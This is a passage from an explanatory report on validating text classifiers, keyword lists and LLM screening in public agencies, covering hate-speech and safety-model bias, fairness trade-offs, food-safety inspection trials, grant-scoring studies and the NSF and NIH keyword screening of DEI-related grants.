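Park and colleagues, one of whom works for the editing company that supplied the texts, had no manuscripts by native speakers, so their results cannot confirm the size of the gap that Liang and colleagues reported. A rate of 0% does not by itself show that a detector works, since one that never flagged anything would also achieve it. An agency can learn little about the detector it is considering from a finding that "AI detectors" in general are or are not biased against non-native writers.

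### Too few examples

Classifiers also make more mistakes on kinds of text that were rare in their training data. Attempts to make LLMs safer can worsen this shortage. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) explains that the filters developers use to remove harmful text from training data disproportionately remove text by or about minorities. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites evidence that widely used language-identification programs were more likely to mistake African American English for a foreign language. An agency that discards "non-English" posts before classifying them could lose many posts in African American English without noticing.

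The multilingual test by Sabadin and colleagues shows why an audit should not report false positives alone. These are the results for Qwen3Guard 8B in three of the languages:

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% |

The second column shows that the model fails to recognise most of the hate aimed at Hindi speakers, although they appear to get the best treatment in the first. A larger model helped little in Hindi or Arabic. Averaged over the other nine languages, the chance that the model rated a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one rose from 65% for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 81% for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sabadin and Harding work for a company that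 builds safety systems, but the models and test sentences are public, so others can repeat the test.

Zaghouani advises against translating an English benchmark to get more examples, because translated texts carry over the categories and assumptions of the original language. They also lack the spelling, slang and mixing of languages that make real posts hard to classify.

### Case notes about families

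Most of these audits used tweets, essays or invented sentences. In *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) drew on 3.1 million notes by child-protection workers in an unnamed American county. The county already used a statistical model to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years, using records such as past contact with welfare services. Field and colleagues tested whether adding text from earlier notes to the model would widen racial gaps in its errors.

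They trained one model on the records alone and another on the records and the notes. Each model flagged the riskiest 25% of the 14,417 test cases, 4,133 of which had notes. The table gives the rate for Black children minus the rate for white children, in percentage points.

| Cases | Model | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in share of removals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Records only | +1.1 | −2.9 |
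| All | Records and notes | +0.4 | −4.0 |
| With notes | Records only | +2.7 | −0.9 |
| With notes | Records and notes | +6.2 | −4.4 |

Field and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that the notes made racial bias in risk prediction worse. The results across all cases support that conclusion, since the gaps between Black and white children in false positive rate and in the share flagged both shrank. But most of the children had no notes. Among those who did, the gap in false positive rates more than doubled. Their overall false positive rate also rose, from 32% to 40%, because having notes at all raised a child's predicted risk. Families who had dealt with the agency before were therefore more likely to face another investigation, whatever their race.

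The lower miss rate for Black children may mean that the model protected them better, or only that it flagged more of them. Officials also decide which children to remove from home, and they may be biased, so the "correct" answers in this audit are less reliable than labels based on a codebook.

The clearest gap appeared in software that picks out people's names. A caseworker might use it to search old notes for a relative who could take in a child. If it misses a grandmother's name, the child may go to strangers instead. Field and colleagues tested four programs, and all of them missed Black clients' names more often than white clients'. In notes from open cases, the popular program spaCy found 61% of Black clients' first names and 73% of white clients'. The best program found 96% and 98%. The programs tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Precious".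 Using a more accurate program reduced the gap far more than any adjustment for race is likely to.

Field and colleagues also tested software that works out which words refer to the same person or problem. They found no significant racial gap, but they had at most 165 labelled notes to compare. A test on so few notes could easily miss a gap of several points, so the result is not evidence that the software is fair.

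### Equal by one measure, unequal by another

Suppose an agency has done all this and found that its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups. Each group has 1,000 grants, but 20% of the grants in the first group promote DEI and only 5% in the second do.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Grants that promote DEI | 200 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 45 |
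| Wrong flags | 80 | 95 |
| Precision | 69% | 32% |

Although the error rates are identical, most flags are correct in the first group and most are wrong in the second, so an official who treats all flags alike will make mostly mistaken cancellations in the second group.

The agency could instead try to equalise precision. If recall stays at 90%, one way is to reduce the second group's wrong flags to 20, a false positive rate of 2.1%. Flags would then be equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a grantee whose project doesn't promote DEI would be nearly five times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The other way is to raise the first group's false positive rate to 47.5%, which would harm that group without helping anyone.

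This dispute became famous through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision, with *p* again as the prevalence, gives

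false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If precision is the same in two groups but prevalence differs, the false positive rate and recall cannot both be the same. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at least one of these three measures had to differ between the groups.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for probabilities, using three conditions. The first is that a given probability means the same thing in each group, so that in each group about 70% of the people given a probability of 70% belong to the category. The second is that people who belong to the category have the same average probability in each group. The third is that people who don't belong also have the same average probability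 in each group. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is the same in both groups, and they can hold approximately only if one of those situations approximately holds. The proof applies whether people or software assign the probabilities.

An agency therefore has to choose which inequality to accept. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation. Chouldechova shows that when a flag brings a penalty, unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal penalties. If every flagged grantee lost $100,000 and precision were equalised as above, grantees outside the category would lose an average of $10,000 each in the first group and $2,100 in the second. This is a strong argument for equal false positive rates when flagged grants are cancelled automatically. Precision matters more to an official who reads the flagged files, because it determines how much of that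 work is wasted.

The trade-off becomes less severe as errors become rarer. If an official reads each flagged grant properly and rejects most of the wrong flags, precision rises and the false positive rate falls in both groups. This lowers the risk of being wrongly listed for everyone whose project does not belong on the list, which setting a different cut-off for each group does not do.

### When the category is the group

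Perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, but even a perfect classifier can select projects entirely by the race of the people they study. Suppose a codebook says that a project promotes DEI if it concerns a racial or ethnic minority. A perfect classifier would flag every history of Black churches and no history of white ones. Its false positive rate would be 0% and its recall 100%, whoever the author was, so it would pass every comparison in this section.

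Error rates can't reveal this because they measure departures from the codebook, and here the codebook singles out the group. An agency can see the effect only by comparing otherwise similar projects, such as two humanities grants that differ mainly in the ethnicity of their subjects.

The rule about stated aims is less prone to this problem, because the aim of a history of Black churches is not usually to change who takes part in an activity. But tribal colleges may state such aims more often than other institutions, so even an error-free classifier could flag a larger share of their grants. Whether that difference is acceptable is a legal and policy question, as is the choice of codebook.

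## Testing flags against later outcomes and past decisions

In the tests described so far, the "correct" labels came from people who read the same text as the classifier. Some targets allow a more direct check. If a classifier flags a restaurant as unsafe based on customers' messages, an inspector can examine the kitchen.

### Tweets, searches and restaurant inspections

Health officials in Las Vegas used inspections to test a classifier's flags for three months in early 2015. Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues describe their system in *Deploying nEmesis* (2017). It found people who had tweeted from within 50 metres of a food venue and collected their tweets for the next five days. A trained model scored each tweet for signs of food poisoning, and the system ranked venues by how many customers seemed to have fallen ill. For each flagged venue, the inspector also visited a control venue with a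 similar location, size, cuisine and permit, without knowing which of the two had been flagged.

Inspectors visited 142 venues, half of them flagged. Flagged venues received nine demerits per inspection and control venues six, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). Eleven flagged venues and seven controls got a grade of C or worse, which indicates a serious health hazard. Eleven is 57% more than seven, not 64% as Sadilek and colleagues report, and with 71 venues in each group a gap of four could easily be due to chance. They also estimate that the system could prevent more than 9,000 illnesses a year in Las Vegas, assuming that each of the four extra venues would otherwise have caused an outbreak of average size.

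The trial also shows that a correct label does not guarantee a correct target. Measured against crowdworkers' labels, the tweet model had a precision of 75% and a recall of 96%, but only 11 of the 71 flagged venues (15%) got a C or worse. Someone who tweets about a stomach ache may have one because of a virus or a meal eaten elsewhere. The model's precision was probably below 75% on live tweets, because the test set must have contained a much higher share of tweets indicating illness. Only about one tweet in 2,500 indicated illness, so a random test set of 10,000 would have contained about four such tweets, too few to produce a recall of 96%.

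A successor called FINDER used Google searches and phone locations. In *Machine-learned epidemiology*, Sadilek, Caty and colleagues (2018) trained a model to recognise searches about food poisoning, then calculated what share of each restaurant's visitors made such a search within three days. Las Vegas and Chicago sent inspectors to restaurants with high shares, again without telling the inspectors why.

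| Inspections | Number | Found unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by FINDER, both cities | 132 | 52.3% |
| All others, both cities | 10,786 | 24.7% |
| Flagged by FINDER, Chicago | 71 | 52.1% |
| Prompted by complaints, Chicago | 1,291 | 39.4% |

"Unsafe" here means having any serious violation, so these rates are not comparable with the 15% in the earlier trial. Flagged restaurants were 2.1 times as likely to be unsafe as the others, which is a large difference. The paper's abstract describes them as 3.1 times as likely, but 3.1 is a ratio of odds, adjusted for city and type of restaurant.

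FINDER's test had far more inspections but a weaker comparison, because nobody paired the flagged restaurants with controls. This matters because some inspectors may be stricter than others. *Open Problems in (Un)fairness of the Retail Food Safety Inspection Process* discusses potential biases in individual inspectors. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, found that the model Chicago used to schedule inspections treated them unequally depending on which inspector had carried them out. In the 2015 trial, the same inspector visited both venues in a pair, so a strict inspector would have been strict with both. In the FINDER comparison, some of the gap could come from flagged restaurants getting stricter inspectors by chance.

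Inspectors found no serious violations at nearly half of the restaurants FINDER flagged. These wrong flags did little harm, since the law requires one or two inspections a year anyway and a wrong flag often just made one happen earlier.

### The dispute over Yelp reviews

Two years before the Las Vegas trial, *Where Not to Eat?* (Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2013) tried to predict inspection results from customer reviews on Yelp. The researchers matched 152,000 reviews of Seattle restaurants with about 13,000 inspections. A model using only the words in the reviews distinguished severe offenders from restaurants with no violations 83% of the time, compared with 72% for a model using past inspections. News outlets covered the idea, and Yelp's chief executive said that online reviews could beat "gold standard" health measures.

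Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, could not reproduce the result until Kang and colleagues gave them the code. The code showed that the 83% came from only 612 inspections, 306 with more than 50 penalty points and 306 with none. The sample left out all the inspections in between, which made up 63% of the data. Telling the best restaurants from the worst is much easier than ranking all of them.

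The 306 clean inspections were not randomly selected either, because the code took them in order from a file sorted by restaurant. As a result, 72% of them came from restaurants that appeared more than once, compared with about 12% expected under random selection. When the same restaurant is in both the training and the test data, a model can do well by learning words that identify it, such as "Chipotle", without learning anything about hygiene.

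| Data used | Accuracy from review words | Accuracy from past inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Original 612 inspections | 83% | 72% |
| Same severe cases, random clean ones | 69% | 71% |
| All 13,000 inspections | 62% | 67% |

The last row averages the accuracy on severe cases and the accuracy on the rest. Severe cases made up 2.3% of inspections, so even a model with 83% accuracy on both groups would have a precision of about 10%. At 62% accuracy, precision would be under 4%.

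Altenburger and Ho also predicted the full penalty score and found that reviews did not improve on what the health department already knew. Adding information from Yelp to a model that used past inspections, cuisine and postcode slightly raised the average squared error, from 183.6 to 185.7. Reviews helped only when the model had very little other information.

This is strong evidence against the original claim, but it concerns one city and language methods that are now old. Altenburger and Ho acknowledge that better ways of representing the text might extract more from it. However, *Investigating the Association Between Text-Based Indications of Foodborne Illness from Yelp Reviews* (Shaveet, 2025) later found minimal correlation in New York between signs of illness in reviews and inspection scores. That study compared neighbourhoods, which could hide a relationship for individual restaurants.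 The re-analysis doesn't overturn the Las Vegas trial, which used different text and blind inspections. It does raise the question of how venues flagged by tweets would compare with venues chosen for their poor inspection history, a comparison nobody made.

The dispute was also about who would be inspected. Among the words that Kang and colleagues' model associated with unhygienic restaurants were "noodle", "soy", "pho", "Thai" and "Vietnamese", along with "pizza" and "Italian". To separate hygiene from prejudice, Ho and Altenburger compared restaurants with the same inspection score. They reported in Food Safety News (2019) that customers in New York and Seattle were more likely to complain about the Asian restaurants than about the others. They argue that customers see the dining room, while most of the risk is in the kitchen, and that people tend to blame their last meal even though symptoms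 often take days to appear. FINDER's data fit the second point, since it traced 38% of the illnesses to a restaurant other than the last one visited, although that figure is the model's own inference.

A department that sent inspectors wherever customers complained would therefore inspect Asian restaurants more often than their hygiene justified. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Ho and Altenburger (2019) tested a statistical remedy that includes the contested characteristic when training the model, then averages over it when making predictions. They found that the remedy may not work well when groups differ greatly in the other predictors. For example, if almost every review that mentions pho is of an Asian restaurant, there is little data for estimating what the word predicts about other restaurants.

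### When an agency sees only what it looked for

Restaurants are unusually suited to this kind of test because the law requires inspectors to visit all of them, flagged or not. Most agencies learn the truth only about cases they chose to investigate, which is known as the selective labels problem. D'Amour explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026), a study of basketball refereeing, gives the example of courts, where researchers can observe reoffending only among defendants whom a judge released.

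Suppose an agency receives 10,000 invoices, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its classifier flags 400, and investigators find fraud in 200 of them. The agency knows that the classifier's precision is 50%. But it knows only about the frauds the classifier flagged, so recall calculated from its records would be 100%, when the true figure is 40%. If the agency then retrains the classifier on the investigated invoices, the new version learns from the kinds of fraud the old one could already detect.

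To learn about the other 300 frauds, the agency has to investigate some unflagged invoices. A random 5% of the 9,600 unflagged invoices is 480, and about 15 of those would be fraudulent. Each sampled invoice represents 20 unflagged ones, so the estimate is 300 missed frauds. The drawback is that investigators spend most of this time on honest suppliers, who have to put up with an investigation they did nothing to prompt.

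The sample has to be random. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) describes a cybercrime text classifier that was trained and tested on cases its developers had chosen by keyword. Cybercrimes described in other words were unlikely to be in either set, so the test could not show whether the classifier would miss them. The paper proposes adding and dropping cases until the sample resembles the full collection on recorded background characteristics, which helps but cannot correct for unrecorded ones.

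A plain average of the audited cases can still be wrong even if the agency checks a few low-scoring ones. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves this with an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an auditor checks every case above 0.5 and one in ten of the rest. The average among audited cases is 0.70 if each case's true value equals its score, and 0.30 if it equals one minus the score, although the average across all cases is 0.50 either way. The weighting used earlier for flagged and unflagged grants removes this error.

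Sampling only the unflagged cases takes less work than sampling the whole collection, because a classifier's misses are all among the cases it didn't flag. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) works through a collection in which 70% of the items are unflagged. Finding no misses in 300 unflagged items gives the same assurance as finding none in 431 items drawn from the whole collection. The saving is greater when a classifier flags most of the collection. An agency that flags 4% of its invoices would save only about 4% of the work, but it would still have to sample the unflagged invoices to check for misses.

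Misses may also cluster, and an agency that checks only its flags will not find them. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines an LLM that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. The labels passed a precision check, but among the kinds of job where remote work was most likely, as many as 26% of the advertisements without the label were for remote jobs.

### Past decisions as the benchmark

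When there is nothing to inspect, an agency may test a classifier against decisions it has already made. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) did this with 959 proposals to an Indian national funding programme. A screening committee had sent 323 to peer review and rejected 636. The researchers compared the committee's decisions with those of a keyword list and an LLM, both of which read only the proposals' objectives.

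| | Keyword list | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Selected proposals it kept | 255 | 148 |
| Selected proposals it excluded | 68 | 175 |
| Rejected proposals it let through | 115 | 96 |
| Recall | 79% | 46% |
| Precision | 69% | 61% |

Wrongly excluding a proposal is worse here than letting a weak one through, because peer reviewers can still turn down a weak proposal but never see an excluded one. The LLM would have excluded more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted reviewed.

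The study shows that a carefully built keyword list can beat a carelessly chosen LLM, but not that keyword lists are better in general. Experts wrote this list for the programme's priorities, and the paper does not report testing it on proposals they had not seen. The researchers deliberately made the LLM system cautious by adding rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases, which may account for some of the 175 exclusions. They also don't name the model, so readers can't tell how it compares with current ones. An agency should therefore check how well its own list or LLM works before using it.

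The 175 exclusions are harder to interpret because they are disagreements with one committee, and the paper does not report how often a second committee would have made the same choices.

### When reviewers disagree with each other

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues could measure that kind of disagreement in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026). They had six LLMs score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with varied prompts, and the researchers averaged the results. The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order and 0 means none.

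| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LLM with one reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer with another | 0.24 |
| LLM with one panel member | 0.14 |
| One panel member with another | 0.38 |

The LLM came close to matching a single reviewer, but only because reviewers agree so little. Given two applications, it would choose the one with the higher average reviewer score 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The panel members agreed more, perhaps partly because they had all seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own.

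Low agreement between reviewers limits how well any system can predict their scores. Suppose each reviewer's score combines a judgment that all reviewers share with an independent personal element. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, even a perfect measure of the shared judgment would correlate with one reviewer's scores at only √0.24, or 0.49. On the same assumption, the LLM's scores correlate with the shared judgment at about 0.19 / 0.49 = 0.39, compared with 0.49 for a single human reviewer's scores. That is a respectable result for a fairly small model that saw only two sections of each application, and stronger models might do better.

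But reviewers may agree for reasons other than merit. They may all favour famous universities or fashionable topics, and a system that predicted their scores perfectly would favour them too. Agreement with past decisions shows that a system can reproduce those decisions, which is useful to a funder that wants consistency and is satisfied with its record. It doesn't show that the decisions were right. Thelwall and colleagues point out that following up funded projects wouldn't show this either, since a good idea can fail for reasons nobody could foresee. Most rejected projects never happen, so their outcomes can't be observed, which is the selective labels problem again.

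The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain uses human checks to limit the harm when its system wrongly flags a grant application. Its staff and partners describe the pilot in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024). The foundation trained the system on successful applications from earlier years. In 2025, the system marked 122 of 714 applications as having a low chance of success, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Two experts take a quick look at each marked application, and the foundation rejects it without a full review only if both also find it weak. It makes sense to put the checks on marked applications, because a weak application that the system misses still goes on to full review.

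The foundation still does not know how many good applications it loses, because a quick look may miss what a full review would find. It could estimate the number by sending a random sample of rejected applications to full review, without telling the reviewers which ones they were, and counting how many would have won funding.

### Which targets an outcome can test

Contamination is the easiest target to test, since an inspector can measure a refrigerator's temperature without reading any tweets. Fraud is harder to test. Investigators can compare an invoice with delivery records and bank statements, but they may have to judge whether a false entry was deliberate, and they may miss a well-hidden fraud. Even so, their evidence comes from outside the text that was classified.

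Later events can't show whether a text had ideological content, such as whether a grant abstract promoted DEI. An official, an appeal panel or a judge can reread the abstract, but that only adds another interpretation. Past cancellations are no better as a benchmark, because they only record what officials decided. If a classifier chose which grants to cancel, using those cancellations to test it is circular.

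An agency could observe related facts, such as whether more students from tribal colleges took up field science after the project. That would test whether the project changed who takes part, but the label in the codebook depends on whether the project stated that aim. A project can state the aim and fail, or bring about the change without intending to. For "promotes DEI", or for "supports terrorism" when it refers to the meaning of a post, the agency has to rely on careful hand coding under a published definition, and the coders may disagree.

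## Keyword screening of research grants in the United States

Enough is public about one American keyword list for "promotes DEI" that outsiders can test it by coding grants by hand. In October 2024, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then in the minority, published a report on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research. They searched the descriptions of 32,198 grants for 699 terms and concluded that 3,483 grants, worth more than $2.05 billion, had promoted DEI or a "neo-Marxist" view of class struggle.

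The staff argued that such projects crowd out other research, produce biased results and damage public trust in science. Surveys showed that this trust had fallen since the COVID-19 pandemic. The staff blamed a federal task force that had told science agencies to consider diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in every aspect of their work. They wanted the NSF to go back to judging projects on merit.

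The report did not itself cancel any grants. But when the committee released the full list in early 2025, its new chairman, Ted Cruz, asked for "significant scrutiny" of the grants on it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*. ProPublica reported that the NSF was reviewing its own grants at the time with a similar list of keywords.

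### From 699 terms to 3,483 grants

The staff looked for DEI terms among the most common words and phrases in NSF grant descriptions and added others from two published glossaries. They then narrowed the matches in several steps.

| Step | Grants left |
|---|---|
| All grants awarded from 20 January 2021 to 4 April 2024 | 32,198 |
| Keep those with at least one listed term | 29,099 |
| Drop those with only one term | 25,981 |
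| Apply a "qualifier" formula | 12,295 |
| Again drop those with only one term | 6,580 |
| Drop those that use ambiguous words in a scientific sense | 3,514 |
| Read 1,461 grants individually and drop 31 | 3,483 |

Ninety per cent of all the grants contained at least one term, which is unsurprising because the list includes "status", "institutional", "barrier" and "female". Yet the printed list would miss the invented prairie project, because it contains phrases such as "increase diversity" and "indigenous communities" but not "diversity", "native" or "tribal" on their own.

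To spare projects such as a study of the diversity of biomes, the staff dropped grants that contained only one term from the matches. This removed only 11% of them, because most descriptions that contained one term also contained another. The qualifier formula removed more than half of what remained. It checked whether words were used together, so it would keep a grant that mentioned "cultural bias" but not one that used "cultural" and "bias" separately. The report gives only this example, which is not enough for others to repeat the step.

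Some of the remaining grants were plainly scientific, including research on black holes. The staff searched for words with several meanings, such as "black" and "barrier", and cut the list again, by nearly half. The report describes the removed grants as "without true scientific purpose", which is presumably a mistake for the opposite.

The staff read every grant over $1 million and some smaller ones, but 2,053 grants were put on the final list without being read individually. The report's description of its methods mentions no check of the 28,715 grants left off the list, so the list's recall is unknown.

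The report counts a grant as DEI if it falls into any of five categories: status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice. Its brief descriptions of these categories conflict on a very common case, a science project that also promises outreach to underrepresented groups. The status category covers grants that describe people as members of an underrepresented population, which seems to include such projects. The gender category is for projects that go beyond trying to bring more women into science, which seems to exclude such projects.

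### Two outside checks

For *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander read the abstracts of 100 grants chosen at random from the database. He classed 40 as "woke", a loose and usually critical term for progressive views on race and gender, 40 as not woke and 20 as borderline.

The 95% confidence interval for the 40% precision estimate runs from about 31% to 50%, or roughly 1,100 to 1,700 of the 3,483 grants. If the borderline cases count as correct flags, precision rises to 60%, with an interval of 50% to 69%.

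Alexander estimated that about 90% of the wrong flags came from a sentence promising some benefit to women or minorities at the end of an otherwise ordinary proposal. One computer security project promised to promote "equitable outcomes for women in computer science" through a school programme. Other wrong flags came from technical language. Alexander suspected that a study of beetle horns was on the list partly because it used the genetic term "cis-regulatory". The printed list has "cisgender" but not "cis", so the study was more likely flagged because its abstract contained "diversified" and "promote diversity", which are both listed.

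Because Alexander chose the grants at random, his result applies to the whole list, within the margin of error. That margin covers only sampling error, not the possibility that another reader might have labelled the same 100 grants differently. Alexander worked alone, labelled all 100 in an hour, published no codebook and knew that the committee had flagged every grant. He thought most cases were clear enough that any fair reader would get similar numbers, but he didn't test this with a second coder.

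The committee's staff apparently judged the grants very differently from Alexander, since they kept 98% of those they checked. They may have seen much the same things in the abstracts as he did but disagreed about what should count as DEI. Most of the disagreement could come from a single rule. If a sentence about outreach is enough to make a project a DEI grant, about 36 of the 40 flags Alexander judged wrong become correct, as do most of his borderline cases, and precision rises to roughly 95%.

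He read only flagged grants, so his sample can't measure the list's recall or the share of all NSF grants that promote DEI. He estimated that 2% to 3% of all science funded under President Biden was woke, but 40% of the list is 4.3% of the 32,198 NSF grants, not counting any that the list missed.

ProPublica's reporters looked for likely mistakes by using one of the LLMs behind ChatGPT to search all of the roughly 3,500 grant descriptions for Marxist propaganda, "woke ideology" or DEI. They then read the full summaries of the grants for which the model found nothing, along with many others. This was a sensible use of an LLM because a person checked each example before publication. However, the reporters were looking for wrong flags rather than drawing a random sample, so their results can't be used to estimate an error rate.

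The examples show why requiring two terms didn't protect ordinary science. A project on the evolution of mint plants used "diversify" for the plants and "female" for a young scientist on the team. A biosensor project used "POC" for "point of care" and "barrier" for part of the device. A device to stop severe bleeding would help "victims" of "trauma".

Some researchers had not written the words that probably put their grants on the list. Dominic Boyer's project on reducing floods in Houston seems to have matched "socioeconomic" and "equal opportunity", which came from the NSF's own description of the funding programme, written during Trump's first term. The same text appears in more than two dozen other grants on the list. A sample with several of these grants would repeat the same mistake, so anyone checking a list should look for shared text before treating each flag as separate evidence.

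Outreach sentences are common partly because the NSF asks for them. It judges proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their scientific merit, and federal law requires it to support participation by underrepresented groups. The committee acknowledges in its report that Congress sometimes requires the NSF to reach communities with fewer resources, such as rural areas, but argues that these grants went further. Cruz's office and the committee's Republican spokesperson did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

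Alexander estimated that reading the whole list at his pace would take one person 34 hours. Two coders working carefully from a codebook would need several times as long, but that is still little time for a list covering $2 billion.

### What agencies acknowledged in the University of California case

In June 2025, the court in *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), a lawsuit over research grants at the University of California, ordered the government to explain how agencies had carried out their policies for terminating grants, including any use of keyword searches or AI tools. A year later, the agencies agreed to a set of written facts instead of handing over evidence through the usual process. The Associated Press' *White House admits it used keywords related to diversity, gender and COVID-19* (2026) reports that these facts included the admission about keyword screening.

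Chambers' *UC Researcher Plaintiffs File for Class Certification and Summary Judgment*, a summary favourable to the researchers, describes a second admission, in which five agencies, including the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), agreed that they had chosen grants because these "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration". The words "or were presumed to" matter for validation because an agency that acts on a presumed viewpoint has not established that the project expresses it, and a keyword match is weak evidence that it does.

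The government defends the terminations as lawful spending choices. In its *Defendants’ Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argues that new presidents routinely bring new priorities, that federal rules let agencies end grants that no longer serve those priorities, and that the First Amendment allows the government to favour some viewpoints when it awards competitive grants. On this view, a flag does not have to show that a researcher did anything wrong.

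The courts have so far mostly sided with the researchers on the First Amendment. In May 2026, a federal appeals court held that the terminations probably violated it, but that a separate claim, about the agencies' failure to explain their decisions, belonged in a different court. On 16 November, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, as ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026) reported. The refusal leaves the order restoring grants in place but does not decide who is right. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) treats a final judgment as still to come as of 22 November.

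The Dispute Index also lists as disputed whether agencies used keywords to choose which grants to end, because the government says it ended grants that no longer fit its priorities. Both accounts could be true, since an agency can use keywords to look for such grants. Even if agencies admitted using keywords, it would still be unclear how many grants were wrongly flagged.

According to the Department of Justice, the Department of Energy, one agency in the case, reviewed more than 2,000 awards individually. It found 624 that failed at least one of its criteria and ended 284 of them. All but one of those 284 were linked to a state that had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and had two senators who sat with the Democrats. The government calls this a rational political reason. A grantee on the list of 624 could not have predicted from even a perfectly accurate review whether the grant would survive,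 because that depended on the state.

Under a proposed settlement described in Lieff Cabraser's *EPA and UC Researchers Reach Proposed Settlement of EPA-Related Claims* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency could end 24 of the researchers' grants only for specified failures to comply with their terms, and only after giving notice. The words in an abstract would no longer be grounds for ending them.

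### The text-analysis tool at NIH

In December 2025, NIH, the main US funder of medical research, introduced a tool that scans the text of grants for terms that may indicate "misalignment" with the administration's priorities. Under the guidance described in NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’*, staff must then evaluate each flagged award themselves. They can renegotiate the project with the researchers, for example by replacing "health equity" with a specific, measurable difference in health. If a project is wholly out of line with the priorities and renegotiation fails, they must end it.

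Andrew Nixon, a health department spokesman, said the tool "was developed to uphold gold-standard scientific rigor" and that research would continue without interruption during the review. He didn't answer questions about who had built it, which terms it searched for or whether it used AI. NIH's director had said in August that there was no list of "banned words". The guidance also says that staff are renegotiating the substance of projects, not just "changing words".

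Staff read each flagged award before acting on it, but a flag still takes up their time and can delay funding. The guidance allows no new funding for an award identified as misaligned until staff have resolved every problem. One NIH employee told NOTUS that a colleague had spent hours on this process with a single researcher.

*Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a June 2026 report that the tool checks for at least 235 terms. In the paper's data, about one in seven continuing NIH awards contained at least one of those terms in the 2024 financial year. If the tool flags every match, staff have thousands of awards to evaluate, and with that much to read they may start to trust the flags.

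A lawsuit against NIH alleges that the agency built the tool from words that appeared frequently in the grants it terminated in 2025. Xie and colleagues have not seen the underlying database, so the claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, a word could be on the list because NIH wrongly terminated several grants that used it, or because the word is common in all medical research.

### How screening changes the text

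NIH had already asked researchers to change their wording. In March 2025, it told staff to look for DEI content before releasing funds. If an award contained DEI language but did not support DEI activities, staff were to ask for a version without it. A court struck down the policy in June, but the edits continued.

Xie and colleagues compared the 2024 and 2025 titles, abstracts and statements of public health relevance of 37,790 awards that continued from one financial year to the next. They used the 235 terms to measure edits, although the tool did not exist when people made those edits. Of 5,461 summaries that contained at least one term in 2024 and still had an abstract in 2025, 2,169 (39.7%) no longer contained any of the terms. In the previous year, only 4 of 5,242 had lost all their terms.

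The editors took context into account instead of deleting every match. When a summary used a term only incidentally, as in "a minority of cells", they removed it in just 2.4% of cases. But when they removed a sentence about diversity, they often removed the name of the study population with it. They also cut such names from sentences they otherwise kept.

When a grant's title named Black populations, the share of Black participants in its clinical trials was 60 percentage points higher than in trials from grants whose titles didn't. NIH also relies on such words for its own statistics. Its software sorts awards by their text into more than 300 categories, and NIH reports the spending in each to Congress.

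| Continuing projects in the minority-health category in 2024 | Number | Still in the category in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary unchanged | 778 | 99.4% |
| Summary no longer named a racial or ethnic population | 281 | 15.7% |

All these projects kept their funding. The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, and NIH may have examined the projects whose summaries changed more closely. Still, the category was so stable for projects with unchanged summaries that a general change in the software is an unlikely explanation.

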